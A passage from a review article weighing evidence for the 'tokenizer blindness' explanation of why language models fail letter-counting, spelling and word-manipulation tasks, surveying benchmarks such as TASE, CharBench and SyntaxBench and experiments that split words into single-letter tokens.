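| Reorder | 91 | 95 |
| Count | 59 | 98 |

Models again did worse with letters than with words, but the right-hand column also has two low scores, for insertion and deletion. These tasks often involved numbered positions, which models handled badly even with whole words. Told to remove the third word from "The Renaissance was a period of cultural and artistic rebirth", GPT-4 removed "Renaissance", Claude and Gemini also cut the wrong words, and only Mistral correctly removed "was". Tokenization does not hide the third word of a sentence as it hides the third letter of a token, so some of the failure on letters must come from difficulty in finding the nth item of anything.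 Shin and Kaneko likewise write that training on tokens may not be the whole cause.

Letter reordering was an exception to the models' poor results. They had to rearrange a word's letters into any new string that used each letter exactly as often as the original did, and they succeeded 88–93% of the time. A model with no information about the letters couldn't do that. Shin and Kaneko suspect that the models learned the skill from the many anagrams on the web, and they note that performance dropped on long or unfamiliar words. The success therefore seems to come from learning, since the letters were no easier to identify from the tokens than in the tasks the models failed.

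### TASE

Zhao and colleagues, who attribute such failures to "tokenizer blindness", built TASE as a broader test. It has ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 35,900 questions in all, and they ran it on more than 30 models. They generated almost all the questions with programs so that they would know the answers in advance.

They divide the tasks into "token awareness" and "structural understanding". The names are confusing, because by "token" they mean a word in English and a single written character in Chinese or Korean, whatever units a tokenizer would produce. The token awareness tasks treat those words or characters as wholes, and the structural tasks concern what is inside them. The examples below are the English ones, and the scores are averages over the three languages:

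| Task | Example | People | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole units* | | | | | |
| Frequency | How often does "homeland" occur in a text? | 89.06 | 96.37 | 94.60 | 58.17 |
| Length | Count the words in a sentence, or write one of exactly 37 words | 98.17 | 93.67 | 52.17 | 20.27 |
| Difference | Find the word that is in only one of two shuffled lists | 92.89 | 55.87 | 24.10 | 16.03 |
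| Sorting | Put three passages in order of length | 96.06 | 89.83 | 77.50 | 24.70 |
| Reordering | Shuffle a text so that no word keeps an old neighbour | 92.67 | 31.60 | 2.87 | 0.17 |
| *Structure* | | | | | |
| Component count | How many i's are in "bursitis incendiary individualistic"? | 98.17 | 75.47 | 75.03 | 49.29 |
| Component manipulation | Make a word from "irrit", "on" and "ati" | 97.56 | 85.17 | 71.70 | 52.77 |
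| Dot matrix | Name a character drawn as a grid of 0s and 1s | 95.61 | 26.95 | 18.70 | 5.90 |
| Riddles | Solve a crossword clue | 46.33 | 52.17 | 38.90 | 22.47 |
| Restoration | Recover a word whose letters a program has swapped for lookalikes | 85.94 | 48.87 | 46.63 | 24.03 |
| **Average** | | **89.24** | **65.60** | **50.22** | **27.38** |

To get human scores, Zhao and colleagues recruited three native speakers of each language, all university-educated and none a specialist in linguistics or computing. The speakers answered 200 questions per task type. The models answered the full set, and any answer they didn't mark off in the required format counted as wrong.

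No model came close to the human average. The best of the 31 models in the results, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 65.60%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 50.22%, and the weakest model scored 7.39%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

#### Three languages

Zhao and colleagues report that models do best in English, then Chinese, then Korean. o3 scored 86.71%, 69.12% and 67.83%, and GPT-4.1 scored 39.89%, 27.87% and 25.75%. Each model's three scores average to more than its overall score above, and the paper doesn't explain why. People did about equally well in English and Korean and slightly worse in Chinese.

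Only 18 of the 31 models scored highest in English, then Chinese, then Korean. Six scored highest in Chinese, all of them developed by Chinese companies. One of these, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, scored 33.16% in Chinese and 18.41% in English. The remaining seven models scored higher in Korean than in Chinese.

Zhao and colleagues offer three reasons for the gap: training text is mostly English, tokenizers designed around alphabets break up Chinese and Korean text badly, and the characters themselves have more internal structure. Only the second is about tokenization. Doubao-pro's reversed order best fits the training-text explanation, since a Chinese developer is likely to train on more Chinese. But a Chinese developer may also build a tokenizer that suits Chinese, and the scores can't be used to separate the two explanations.

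#### What practice changed

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on the tasks. They started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, and used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each practice question the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training strengthens the answers that scored above the group's average. On counting questions the score for an answer that was off by d was

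1 / (1 + d²),

so an exact answer earned 1, an answer off by one earned 0.5, and an answer off by two earned 0.2.

The model's average rose from 11.72% to 20.40%, higher than the 15.98% average of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. When the program gave credit only for perfect answers, the average rose to 16.08%.

The gains were uneven. Scores rose from 4.87% to 27.22% on the length task, from 23.90% to 49.90% on word frequency, and from 20.57% to 32.25% on counting letters and other components. They barely changed on riddles, fell slightly on restoration, and stayed at 0.17% on reordering. The practice questions came from the same generator as the test, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the questions. Still, the model nearly doubled its overall score with the same tokenizer.

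### Does the result confirm tokenizer blindness?

Zhao and colleagues think so. They write that the low structural scores lend "strong empirical support" to the hypothesis.

The main problem is that the evaluation included no similar model that reads bytes. It also didn't sort the questions by how the tokenizer splits each word, which would at least have shown whether the errors follow the tokens. The results show that models that read tokens do worse than people, but people differ from language models in many other ways.

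The models also failed tasks in which letters play no part. The clearest case is reordering, where the model has to shuffle a text so that no two neighbouring words stay neighbours. Randomly shuffling a text of distinct words leaves about two old pairs of neighbours on average, and leaves none about 13% of the time. Of the 31 models, only o3 beat that figure. GPT-4.1 succeeded 0.17% of the time.

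Tokenization of Chinese and Korean can't fully explain the low scores. The task in those languages is about characters, and a tokenizer may merge several characters into one token. But the score is an average over three languages, so a model that did the English version perfectly would have scored at least 33%, and none did. Most models did nearly as badly at finding the odd word out in two shuffled lists, with GPT-4.1 at 16.03% and DeepSeek-R1 at 24.10%.

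Accuracy also fell as sentences got longer. When asked to count the words or characters in a sentence, the average model was right more than 60% of the time for sentences under ten units and less than 20% of the time for those over 75. Tokenization hides these units no more in long sentences than in short ones, so something else must cause the drop.

Of the 31 models, 13 had a higher average score on the structural tasks than on the whole-unit tasks. GPT-4.1 averaged 30.9% on the structural tasks and 23.9% on the others, and DeepSeek-R1's two averages were almost identical. These results count against the claim that models are especially weak at hidden structure, but they don't refute it, because nobody matched the two groups for difficulty. Perhaps the reordering task is very hard for language models.

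The fine-tuning result counts against the strict version of the hypothesis, that a model without access to letters can't do the tasks. Fine-tuning raised the letter-counting score by more than half, so the original model had not reached any limit set by its tokenizer. However, about two-thirds of the overall gain came from the whole-unit tasks, which suggests that the model mostly got better at counting and at controlling the length of its answers. The gap between 20.40% and 89.24% is also large, so the experiment is still consistent with the weaker claim that tokens make the tasks harder.

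Zhao and colleagues also discuss other causes. In their case studies, they describe failures to take apart Chinese and Korean characters as "knowledge gaps" and say that a model can learn the rules. This explanation is compatible with the idea that tokens make the rules harder to learn, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the models are "fundamentally ill-equipped".

#### The riddles

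On riddles, o3 scored 52.17% and people 46.33%. Zhao and colleagues classed riddles as a structural task because the answers depend on how words are written. The English riddles are cryptic crossword clues, such as "Fixing chain etc on wheel finally is complex (9)". The answer is "technical", an anagram of "chain etc" followed by the last letter of "wheel". Finding it should be nearly impossible for a model with no access to letters.

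The human score of 46% doesn't measure how well people see letters, because cryptic clues have conventions that most university graduates have never learned. Some of the Korean riddles also have more than one good answer. One gives the theme "Education" and the opening consonants of two syllables, which fit the Korean words for both "exam" and "mathematics". The English and Chinese riddles came from public collections that may have been in o3's training data, so memorization could account for some of its lead. But other models presumably trained on much of the same web text, and GPT-4.1 scored only 22.47%.

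### What the hypothesis does get right

Apart from the riddles, TASE contains one comparison that favours the hypothesis, although Zhao and colleagues don't draw attention to it. The frequency task requires counting how often a whole unit, such as a word, occurs in a long passage, and the component task requires counting how often a letter or other part occurs in three words. o3 scored 96.37% on frequency and 75.47% on components, while people scored 89.06% and 98.17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also among the strongest models, did better on frequency than on components, the reverse of people.

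Those models beat people on the frequency task, so they aren't just bad at counting. Something about the inside of words makes them less accurate, and an obvious candidate is that tokenization hides the letters. But the comparison between the two tasks is imperfect, because the component scores include the parts of Chinese and Korean characters, the tasks use texts of different lengths, and weaker models such as DeepSeek-V3 did better on components than on frequency.

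The hypothesis also predicts the gap between letters and words in CUTE and in Shin and Kaneko's tests. This gap is harder to attribute to a general weakness at such tasks, because the instructions for letters and words match. The hypothesis further predicts that models will handle single characters easily in Chinese, because they receive most of them separately. Chinese words are often only one or two characters long, and in the tokenizers that Edman and colleagues examined, a token covers 1.2 Chinese characters on average, compared with 3 English letters.

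That is what Edman and colleagues found in EXECUTE. These are the scores for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters:

| Task | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a character | 13.5 | 92.6 |
| Insert a word | 96.6 | 47.5 |
| Swap two characters | 12.7 | 92.1 |
| Swap two words | 90.9 | 33.3 |

The same model is good at letters but bad at words in one language, and the reverse in the other. In Shin and Kaneko's smaller test, GPT-4 also did better in Chinese than in English on all five tasks they gave it in both languages. TASE's order of languages differs partly because it tests the parts inside a Chinese character, which a token doesn't show even when it contains only one character.

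Edman and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the Chinese word scores: editing a word may mean changing several tokens instead of one. This explanation also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, so it supports a broader version of the hypothesis, that models work best on whatever unit the tokenizer gives them.

The Amharic results complicate this. Tokenizers have so little Amharic in their vocabularies that they usually split each character into three tokens, one per byte. Llama 3.3 averaged 96.4% on the Amharic tasks, compared with 75.2% on the English ones, which fits the hypothesis because the tokens don't hide any letters. But the model did as well on Amharic words as on Amharic characters, even though Amharic words take several times as many tokens as English ones. Edman and colleagues suspect that the model does well because it has learned too little Amharic to tend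 to write real Amharic words, and that its English scores are low partly because it has learned English so well.

### Scores since TASE

Newer models have closed some of these gaps while still reading tokens. Hou and colleagues tested models on practical letter tasks in their benchmark, SubTokenTest. When models had to rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes, GPT-4 got none of the logs right and GPT-5 got all of them. On converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences from one notation to another, GPT-4 scored 32% and GPT-5 97%. On ciphers, the score rose only from 25% to 40%. Hou and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning models that write out a token's letters before working on them.

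Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models on English words and random strings. Models with at least 27 billion parameters were assessed on four tasks: giving a string's length, checking whether it contains a letter, recognising a palindrome, and picking the longest of several strings. Accuracy was at least 90% in 25 of 32 combinations of model setting and task. The letter-checking task, on which Llama 3.1 8B was not far above chance, is now close to solved for these larger models.

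Other letter tasks remain hard. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly counted the single-letter edits separating two strings 89% of the time, but none of the other models tested scored above 43%. The best model was right 6.75% of the time when asked to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words. That task combines hidden letters with a very long count, so tokens alone can't explain the low score. Larni and colleagues did, however, run the check that TASE lacks, sorting their words by the number of tokens in each.

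## Do the tokens in a word predict which letter questions fail?

If tokens hide letters from a model, its errors on letter questions should depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. Researchers can check this without changing the model or the questions, using only the model's answers and its tokenizer.

It is less obvious which words should be harder. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, starts from the fact that a word is its tokens joined end to end, so a letter's count in the word is the sum of its counts in the tokens. The three r's in "strawberry", for example, are one in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry".

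A vocabulary is finite, so a model could store these letter counts for every token and add them up without knowing where in a token the letters are. It could make mistakes in recalling the counts or in adding them. Recall should be harder for long tokens, since they contain more letters, and addition should be harder when there are many tokens. But if two words are equally long, the one with more tokens has shorter tokens on average, so its counts should be easier to recall but harder to add. The tokenizer blindness hypothesis therefore makes a clear prediction about the length of tokens but not about their number.

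### CharBench

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, ran this test on a large scale. They sampled 175,000 strings from MiniPile, a small subset of the Pile, and balanced them across lengths from 4 to 10 characters. Templates turned the strings into questions, and short programs computed the answers. They chose seven models from 2023 and 2024 with public tokenizers and told them to reply with only the final number, so the models couldn't spell out the word first.

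| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.34% | 89.45% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 47.96% | 65.51% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.64% | 64.65% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.37% | 63.14% |

(Positions start from 0, so the c in "cheese" is at position 0.)

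Questions like the strawberry one were the easiest of the four kinds. Uzan and Pinter then scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and correlated the scores with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in correctness that is associated with the property.

| Property | Count a letter: average | GPT-4o | First position: average | GPT-4o | Last position: average | GPT-4o |
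|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.209 | −0.099 | −0.185 | −0.136 | −0.185 | −0.180 |
| Correct answer | −0.307 | −0.340 | −0.306 | −0.170 | 0.071 | −0.126 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.059 | −0.039 | 0.020 |
| Letters per token | −0.136 | −0.083 | −0.160 | −0.158 | −0.134 | −0.185 |
| Length of the token with the letter | | | −0.230 | −0.245 | −0.148 | −0.259 |

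In letter counting, the number of times the letter occurs accounts for about 9% of the variation in models' success, and the number of tokens in the word accounts for about 0.2%. Models do worse when the letter occurs more often, almost regardless of how many tokens the word has. Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenization is only weakly related to success at counting.

For questions about letter positions, they conclude the opposite. On both position tasks, the strongest correlate of GPT-4o's accuracy is the length of the token that contains the letter. Accuracy falls sharply as that token gets longer, as the hypothesis predicts. Token length predicts GPT-4o's errors better than word length does, so it can't just be a proxy for word length. The result also fits the lower accuracy on later letters in Hiraoka and Inui's spelling test, though all four of their models still got the fifth letter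 right more than 70% of the time.

The result is less general than Uzan and Pinter's summary implies. On each position task, token length was the strongest correlate for only two of the seven models. Three of the weaker models did much better on the last-position task when the letter was near the end of the word, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.47. Those models may have been guessing a late position, since Uzan and Pinter report that models tended to give positions that were too high on this task. GPT-4o's correlation of −0.245 is also modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation.

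### The number of tokens at a fixed word length

The near-zero correlations for the number of tokens look like evidence against the hypothesis. But long words have more tokens and are harder anyway, which on its own should make the correlation clearly negative. Something seems to offset the effect of length. The standard way to separate the two is a partial correlation, which estimates how correctness varies with the number of tokens among words of the same length:

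(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

r₁ is the correlation between correctness and the number of tokens, r₂ is the correlation between correctness and word length, and r₃ is the correlation between word length and the number of tokens. Uzan and Pinter give r₁ and r₂ but not r₃. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured r₃ as 0.466 for 2,007 English words and the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

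With that value, the partial correlation is about +0.06 for letter counting, averaged over the models, and +0.14 for GPT-4o at finding a first position. So among words of the same length, those with more and shorter tokens would be slightly easier, as the hypothesis predicts. These estimates are rough because the 0.466 comes from other words and another tokenizer. But the correlation for letter counting stays positive as long as r₃ is above 0.23, and GPT-4o's does for any r₃ above zero.

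Tuck and Verma's own results are less favourable to the hypothesis. They gave Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. For the Qwen3 models, the number of tokens in a word had a partial correlation of −0.004 with whether the models found it, controlling for length. Length had a partial correlation of −0.399, controlling for the number of tokens. They conclude that long words are harder because of their letters, and that how the tokenizer splits them hardly matters.

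But the puzzle requires a model to produce words, whereas a letter question gives it the word. Single-token words are mostly common ones, which are easier for a model to produce. That advantage could cancel out any difficulty caused by their letters being hidden inside a token.

When Edman and colleagues removed the CUTE words that weren't single tokens, the gap between letter tasks and word tasks barely changed. This suggests that the number of tokens also predicts little because splitting a word into two tokens still leaves most of its letters inside a longer chunk.

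### Repeated letters and the case of "berry"

The strongest argument that counting is the problem comes from *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, by Fu, Ferrando and colleagues. They asked eight models how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 randomly chosen words, and marked an answer wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

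In their correlations, a positive number means more errors:

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Surplus letters (letters minus different letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 |

"Unbelievable" has twelve letters, eight of them different, so its surplus is four. The surplus was the best predictor of errors for every model. The models rarely reported letters that weren't in the word, but their error rates rose steeply when a letter occurred more than once. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise letters but can't count them.

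The top two rows of the table also count against a simple version of the knowledge explanation, which predicts many more errors on rare words and tokens. Rarity has little or no effect in those rows.

The prompt's only worked example is "strawberry", and the sample answer, as Fu and colleagues print it, mistakenly leaves out the t. This error may have encouraged models to drop letters, but it's unlikely to explain why repeated letters were so much harder.

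The more serious difficulty is that an effect of repeated letters can itself be an effect of tokens, which Fu and colleagues raise as a possibility. "Berry" is a single token for GPT-4o, and it has two r's. Suppose that a model has learned which letters each token contains but not how many times each one occurs. It would then make these errors, even if its addition were perfect:

| Word and split | Letter | Correct sum | The model's sum |
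|---|---|---|---|
| str, aw, berry | r | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| un, bel, ievable | e | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| un, bel, ievable | l | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| " strawberry" as one token | r | 3 | 1 |

All of this model's errors are on repeated letters, but they occur because it has not learned which letters "berry" contains. Sorting its answers by repetition would make counting look like the cause. The number of tokens wouldn't reveal the cause either, because the model fails on "strawberry" whether the word is split into three tokens or kept as one.

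Fu and colleagues looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word and compared cases where both copies are in one token with cases where they are in two. The imaginary model above would fail when both are in one token and succeed when they are in two. The real models made about as many errors in both cases, so missing knowledge of double letters can't be the whole explanation.

The test doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause, though. A letter that occurs once in each of two tokens is still inside a longer token both times, so the hypothesis also predicts errors there. The two groups of words probably differ in length as well. Words with the letter in separate tokens must have at least two tokens, which makes them longer on average, and longer words produced more errors. If the groups were matched for length, double letters inside one token might turn out to be harder after all.

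A model can also fail on repeated letters without reading the word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models 10,000 counting questions, divided equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the basic Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time. A model that always answers "1" is right about every letter that occurs once and wrong about every letter that repeats, so its errors correlate strongly with repetition.

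A habit like this may have affected CharBench too. Mistral 7B ranked last of the seven models on three of the four tasks, but on letter counting it beat Llama 3.3, which has ten times as many parameters, by almost 10 points. Its accuracy also correlated most strongly with the size of the correct answer, at −0.531. Both results would follow if it tended to give low numbers and most of the correct answers were low.

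Datta and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens in a word rose, but they didn't control for the word's length. Longer words have more tokens and more repeated letters, so a model that always answers "1" would show the same trend.

Measurements inside the models also run into this problem. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 open models to read off letter counts. The probes did no better than simple predictors that used only facts such as the word's length, the letters in it and the letter in question. To measure anything more, the researchers had to choose examples in which these facts did not help predict the answer.

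### English words and random strings

Larni and colleagues favor tokenization as the explanation, and call it a "confounder" in tests of letter skills. Researchers often attribute poor results on nonsense strings to unfamiliarity. To test that, they compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. They found a statistically significant difference in 25 of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25.

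They attribute this to the tokens, which average 3.2 letters in the English words and 1.9 in the random strings. A study that compared the two without checking the tokens could mistake an effect of the tokenizer for an effect of familiarity. Because the words and strings are matched in length, this comparison is better evidence for the hypothesis than a correlation across ordinary words. Its weakness, shared with the random strings in CUTE, is that using random strings also removes any pull towards familiar words. The effect also didn't appear in every model. With four worked examples, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model gave the correct length for 97% of random strings and 79% of English words, but the 2-billion version did better on the English words, at 75.5% against 64%.

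Larni and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. When they grouped the string-length questions by number of tokens, the accuracy of models answering without written reasoning fell from 97.7% on single-token English words to 46.2% on those of six or more tokens. They attribute the errors to letters hidden inside tokens, but letters are most completely hidden in single-token words, which had the best scores. Words of six or more tokens are also long, and the groups weren't matched for length.

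Accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but this comparison isn't matched for length either. At the average token sizes, four tokens make about 8 random letters or 13 English ones. The task also asks for the total length, so a model needs to know only how long each token is. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks token lengths well when it breaks lines, so the decline looks more like trouble adding the lengths. Gemma 4, for example, read "undeclared" as "unde", "cl", "ared" and answered 11 instead of 4 + 2 + 4 = 10.

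#### With and without thinking

Some models have a thinking mode, which turns their written reasoning on or off. Written reasoning can expose a word's letters, so Larni and colleagues compared results with thinking on and off. With thinking on, accuracy fell from 100% for single-token words to 75% for words of six or more tokens, a smaller decline than with thinking off. But the three Qwen3.5 models ran only with thinking off, so the two declines come from different sets of models.

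Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, ran in both modes. Its scores at recognising palindromes were mixed:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the model recognised 91% of real palindromes without thinking but only 77% with it, and it rejected nearly all non-palindromes in both cases. Larni and colleagues suggest that when a model already gets a task almost entirely right, written reasoning adds more chances for error than it removes.

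The other two models tested in both modes provide little further evidence. When given four examples, Gemma 4 scored the same in both modes on four of the six tasks, so the setting may not have changed how it answered. DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning in its "non-thinking" setting, which only stopped the reasoning from being recorded.

#### The unsolved position task

Models did poorly in every mode at copying the text between two numbered positions, and none scored above 7% with four examples. Size didn't help, since the Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both scored 0.5%. Larni and colleagues blame the need to keep a running count of characters over a long text. The random documents give little support to the idea that hidden letters are the main obstacle. Their tokens should be shorter, which would hide fewer letters, but GPT-OSS-20B, the best model, scored 5.5% on them and 8% on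 the English ones. However, the random documents were also longer, averaging 3,593 characters against 2,128, which makes the position harder to track.

### Holding the word fixed

Boman lists the requirements for a fair test: real and invented words, a balance of lengths and correct answers, and a record of the token IDs each model received. The last requirement is easy to overlook. Fu and colleagues list "strawberry" as three tokens for GPT-4o, but their printed prompt has a space before the word, which makes it a single token. The splits they compared with the errors may therefore differ from the ones the model received.

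Boman's most direct proposal is to change only how a word is split into tokens, which keeps its length, familiarity and repeated letters the same. Boman reports no results, but other researchers have run experiments that change how words are split.

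## Does splitting words into letters repair the failure?

The simplest way to change how a model receives a word is to type dashes between the letters, so that the tokenizer no longer splits "strawberry" into chunks of several letters. With an open model, researchers can also bypass the tokenizer and pass in one token per letter, which leaves the text unchanged. If the errors occur because tokens hide a word's letters, either change should raise the scores.

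Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tried both and found no consistent gain. For 500 English words, they asked GPT-4o and eight open chat models with 7 to 16 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in the word, whether the word contains a given substring, how many letters it has, and how many distinct letters it has. On the letter-counting question, GPT-4o was right 82% of the time and the open models between 27% and 61%.

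Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In a separate test, they split the word into one-letter tokens and tokenized the rest of the question as usual. They also tried ten distortions, such as shuffling the letters or deleting one. They counted a noticeable improvement as confirming the tokenization explanation, and similar or worse scores as refuting it. Scores stayed about the same or fell, and no change to the text helped every model, so they rejected the explanation.

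Forcing one-letter tokens is the best part of this test because it changes only the tokens. Changing the text gives weaker evidence. Deleting the w leaves "straberry", which a tokenizer will still cut into chunks. Dashes expose the letters, but they also change the literal answers to three of the four questions, since "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" has 19 characters instead of 10, has nine different characters instead of eight, and doesn't contain "raw". One distortion replaces each letter with another, and in the printed example "strawberry" becomes "abcdefghhi". The first r becomes c and the other two become h, so the correct count is no longer three.

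In the letter-counting test, the letter in question always occurs at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so the right answer is 1 for at least 77% of the words. A program that always answered "1" would have beaten all eight open models. Those models must often have counted too high, as Llama 3 did when it found two a's in "confusable". If a model answers "2" because the plural in "how many a's" suggests more than one, splitting the word into letters may not help.

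Wording also had a large effect. Llama 3's score ranged from 25% to 55% across four rephrasings of the letter-counting question, and from 43% to 83% across four rephrasings of the question about different letters. Xu and Ma point out that no rewording helped consistently, but swings this large could easily hide a modest gain from splitting the words.

### Strings of a's and b's

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* reports the opposite result. Its researchers generated random strings of two letters, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and wrote each string in four formats:

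- As a bare string ("abba"), which tokenizers cut into chunks of two to four letters.
- With spaces, which give each letter its own token but usually merge the space into it.
- With commas and spaces, which have a similar effect.
- As a list of quoted letters, which makes each letter a token with nothing attached.

GPT-4o mini counted the a's in every format, once with an immediate answer and once step by step, with instructions to keep a running total. These are its scores in percent:

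| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20, step by step | 20–30, immediate | 20–30, step by step | 30–40, immediate | 30–40, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quoted letters | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For strings of 20 to 30 letters, quoting the letters raised step-by-step accuracy from 9% to 82%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only step by step, also did better with separated letters. On the longest strings, it scored 51% with bare strings, 87% with quoted letters and 91% with commas between letters. The researchers suspect that quotes did worse than commas because the extra tokens made the model's written steps too long.

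The direction of the errors also suggests that tokenization is the cause. When GPT-4o mini got a long bare string wrong, it always counted too few a's, as a model would if it overlooked letters inside its tokens. In one transcript, it listed the letters of a 20-letter bare string one at a time, but the list stopped at character 18 and had two a's where the string has three in a row. It counted the a's on its list correctly and so answered five instead of six. In contrast, the baseline model that wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y spelled the word correctly and then miscounted.

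Tokenization can't fully explain the failure, though. Even when every letter was a separate token, GPT-4o mini counted b's better than a's and z's better than e's. In quoted lists of 80 to 100 letters, it counted z's correctly 62% of the time and e's 52%. The researchers suspect that the tokens for common letters carry other associations ("a" is also a word), which would make them harder to pick out.

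### Why the two studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test different strings. A model may already know how to spell a word like "confusable", so splitting it into letters may add no information, and it removes a familiar token. A string like "abbab" rarely appears in text, so a model has had little chance to learn which letters its tokens contain and loses nothing when they are split.

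The way the models answered matters more. Xu and Ma didn't ask for written steps in their splitting test, though they tried them separately and found that they helped a great deal. Without steps, GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing from quoted letters on strings of more than 20 letters (15.1% against 15.8%, and 6.4% against 7.9%). The very large gains appeared only when the letters were separated and the model also counted them one by one. The data therefore conflict less than the conclusions. The shortest strings are an exception, because separating their letters raised the accuracy of immediate answers by 16 to 26 percentage points, and Xu and Ma saw no comparable gain with real words.

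Adding quotation marks changes the text as well as the tokens. A quoted list looks like program code and may prompt a model to go through it item by item. That would raise the score even if the model could already identify the letters in the unquoted string. The only way to avoid this problem is to force a different tokenization of the same text.

### Can a model read one-letter tokens?

One objection to Xu and Ma's conclusion is that a model trained on subword tokens has rarely seen words as strings of single letters. The unfamiliar input could hurt its performance enough to cancel out the benefit of seeing the letters, leaving scores flat even if tokenization were to blame.

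Xu and Ma also tested whether models fail because their training included too little letter-level text. They gave the models film reviews and tweets split into letters and asked for the sentiment. Accuracy fell only slightly and stayed far above chance, which shows that models can read text in this form. Xu and Ma also take the result as evidence against the missing-training explanation, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because recognising "terrible" from its letters doesn't require knowing which letters are inside the token for "terrible".

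Xu and Ma's training experiment favours the explanation they reject. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples, and its score on that task rose from 35% to 70%. The practice answers included written reasoning, so the model may have learned to spell words out rather than learning which letters its tokens contain. Its score on counting the different letters in a word fell from 58% to 35%, which also suggests it had learned a routine for one question.

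Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured how much unfamiliar tokens reduce performance. They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, replacing the usual tokens with single letters but leaving the text unchanged. On average, Qwen2.5 kept 91% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 79% and OLMo 2 kept 62%. So the objection is partly right, to a degree that depends on the model.

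They then tried tasks on which they expected finer tokens to help Llama 3.1. The table puts those scores beside two of the general benchmarks:

| Task | Usual tokens | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| List words whose initials form an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| CUTE (letter and word tasks together) | 68.0 | 52.7 |
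| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 68.2 | 44.2 |

Letter counting improved by seven points even though the same kind of input lowered Llama's score on exam questions by 24 points, so the benefit of making the letters visible may be larger than seven points. The choice of words may explain why Xu and Ma saw no such gain. Zheng and colleagues used only words that are single tokens for Llama and always asked about the most frequent letter, so the letters were completely hidden before splitting and the answers were often above 1. Still, the model was wrong more than a quarter of the time with every letter visible, and hidden letters can't have caused those errors.

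The biggest gain in the table is on a coding task, which hardly requires spelling. One-letter tokens make the input several times longer, which gives the model more positions to compute over. This might help with code even if seeing individual letters does not. If so, the extra positions could also explain part of the gain in letter counting.

Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic test is easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 normally splits 1000000 into "100", "000", "0". When they regrouped the digits from the right, into "1", "000", "000", accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Commas had helped GPT-3 with sums, but Gwern couldn't tell whether they helped by changing the tokens or just by putting the numbers in a familiar format. Zheng and colleagues added no commas, so the token boundaries themselves make a large difference, at least for arithmetic.

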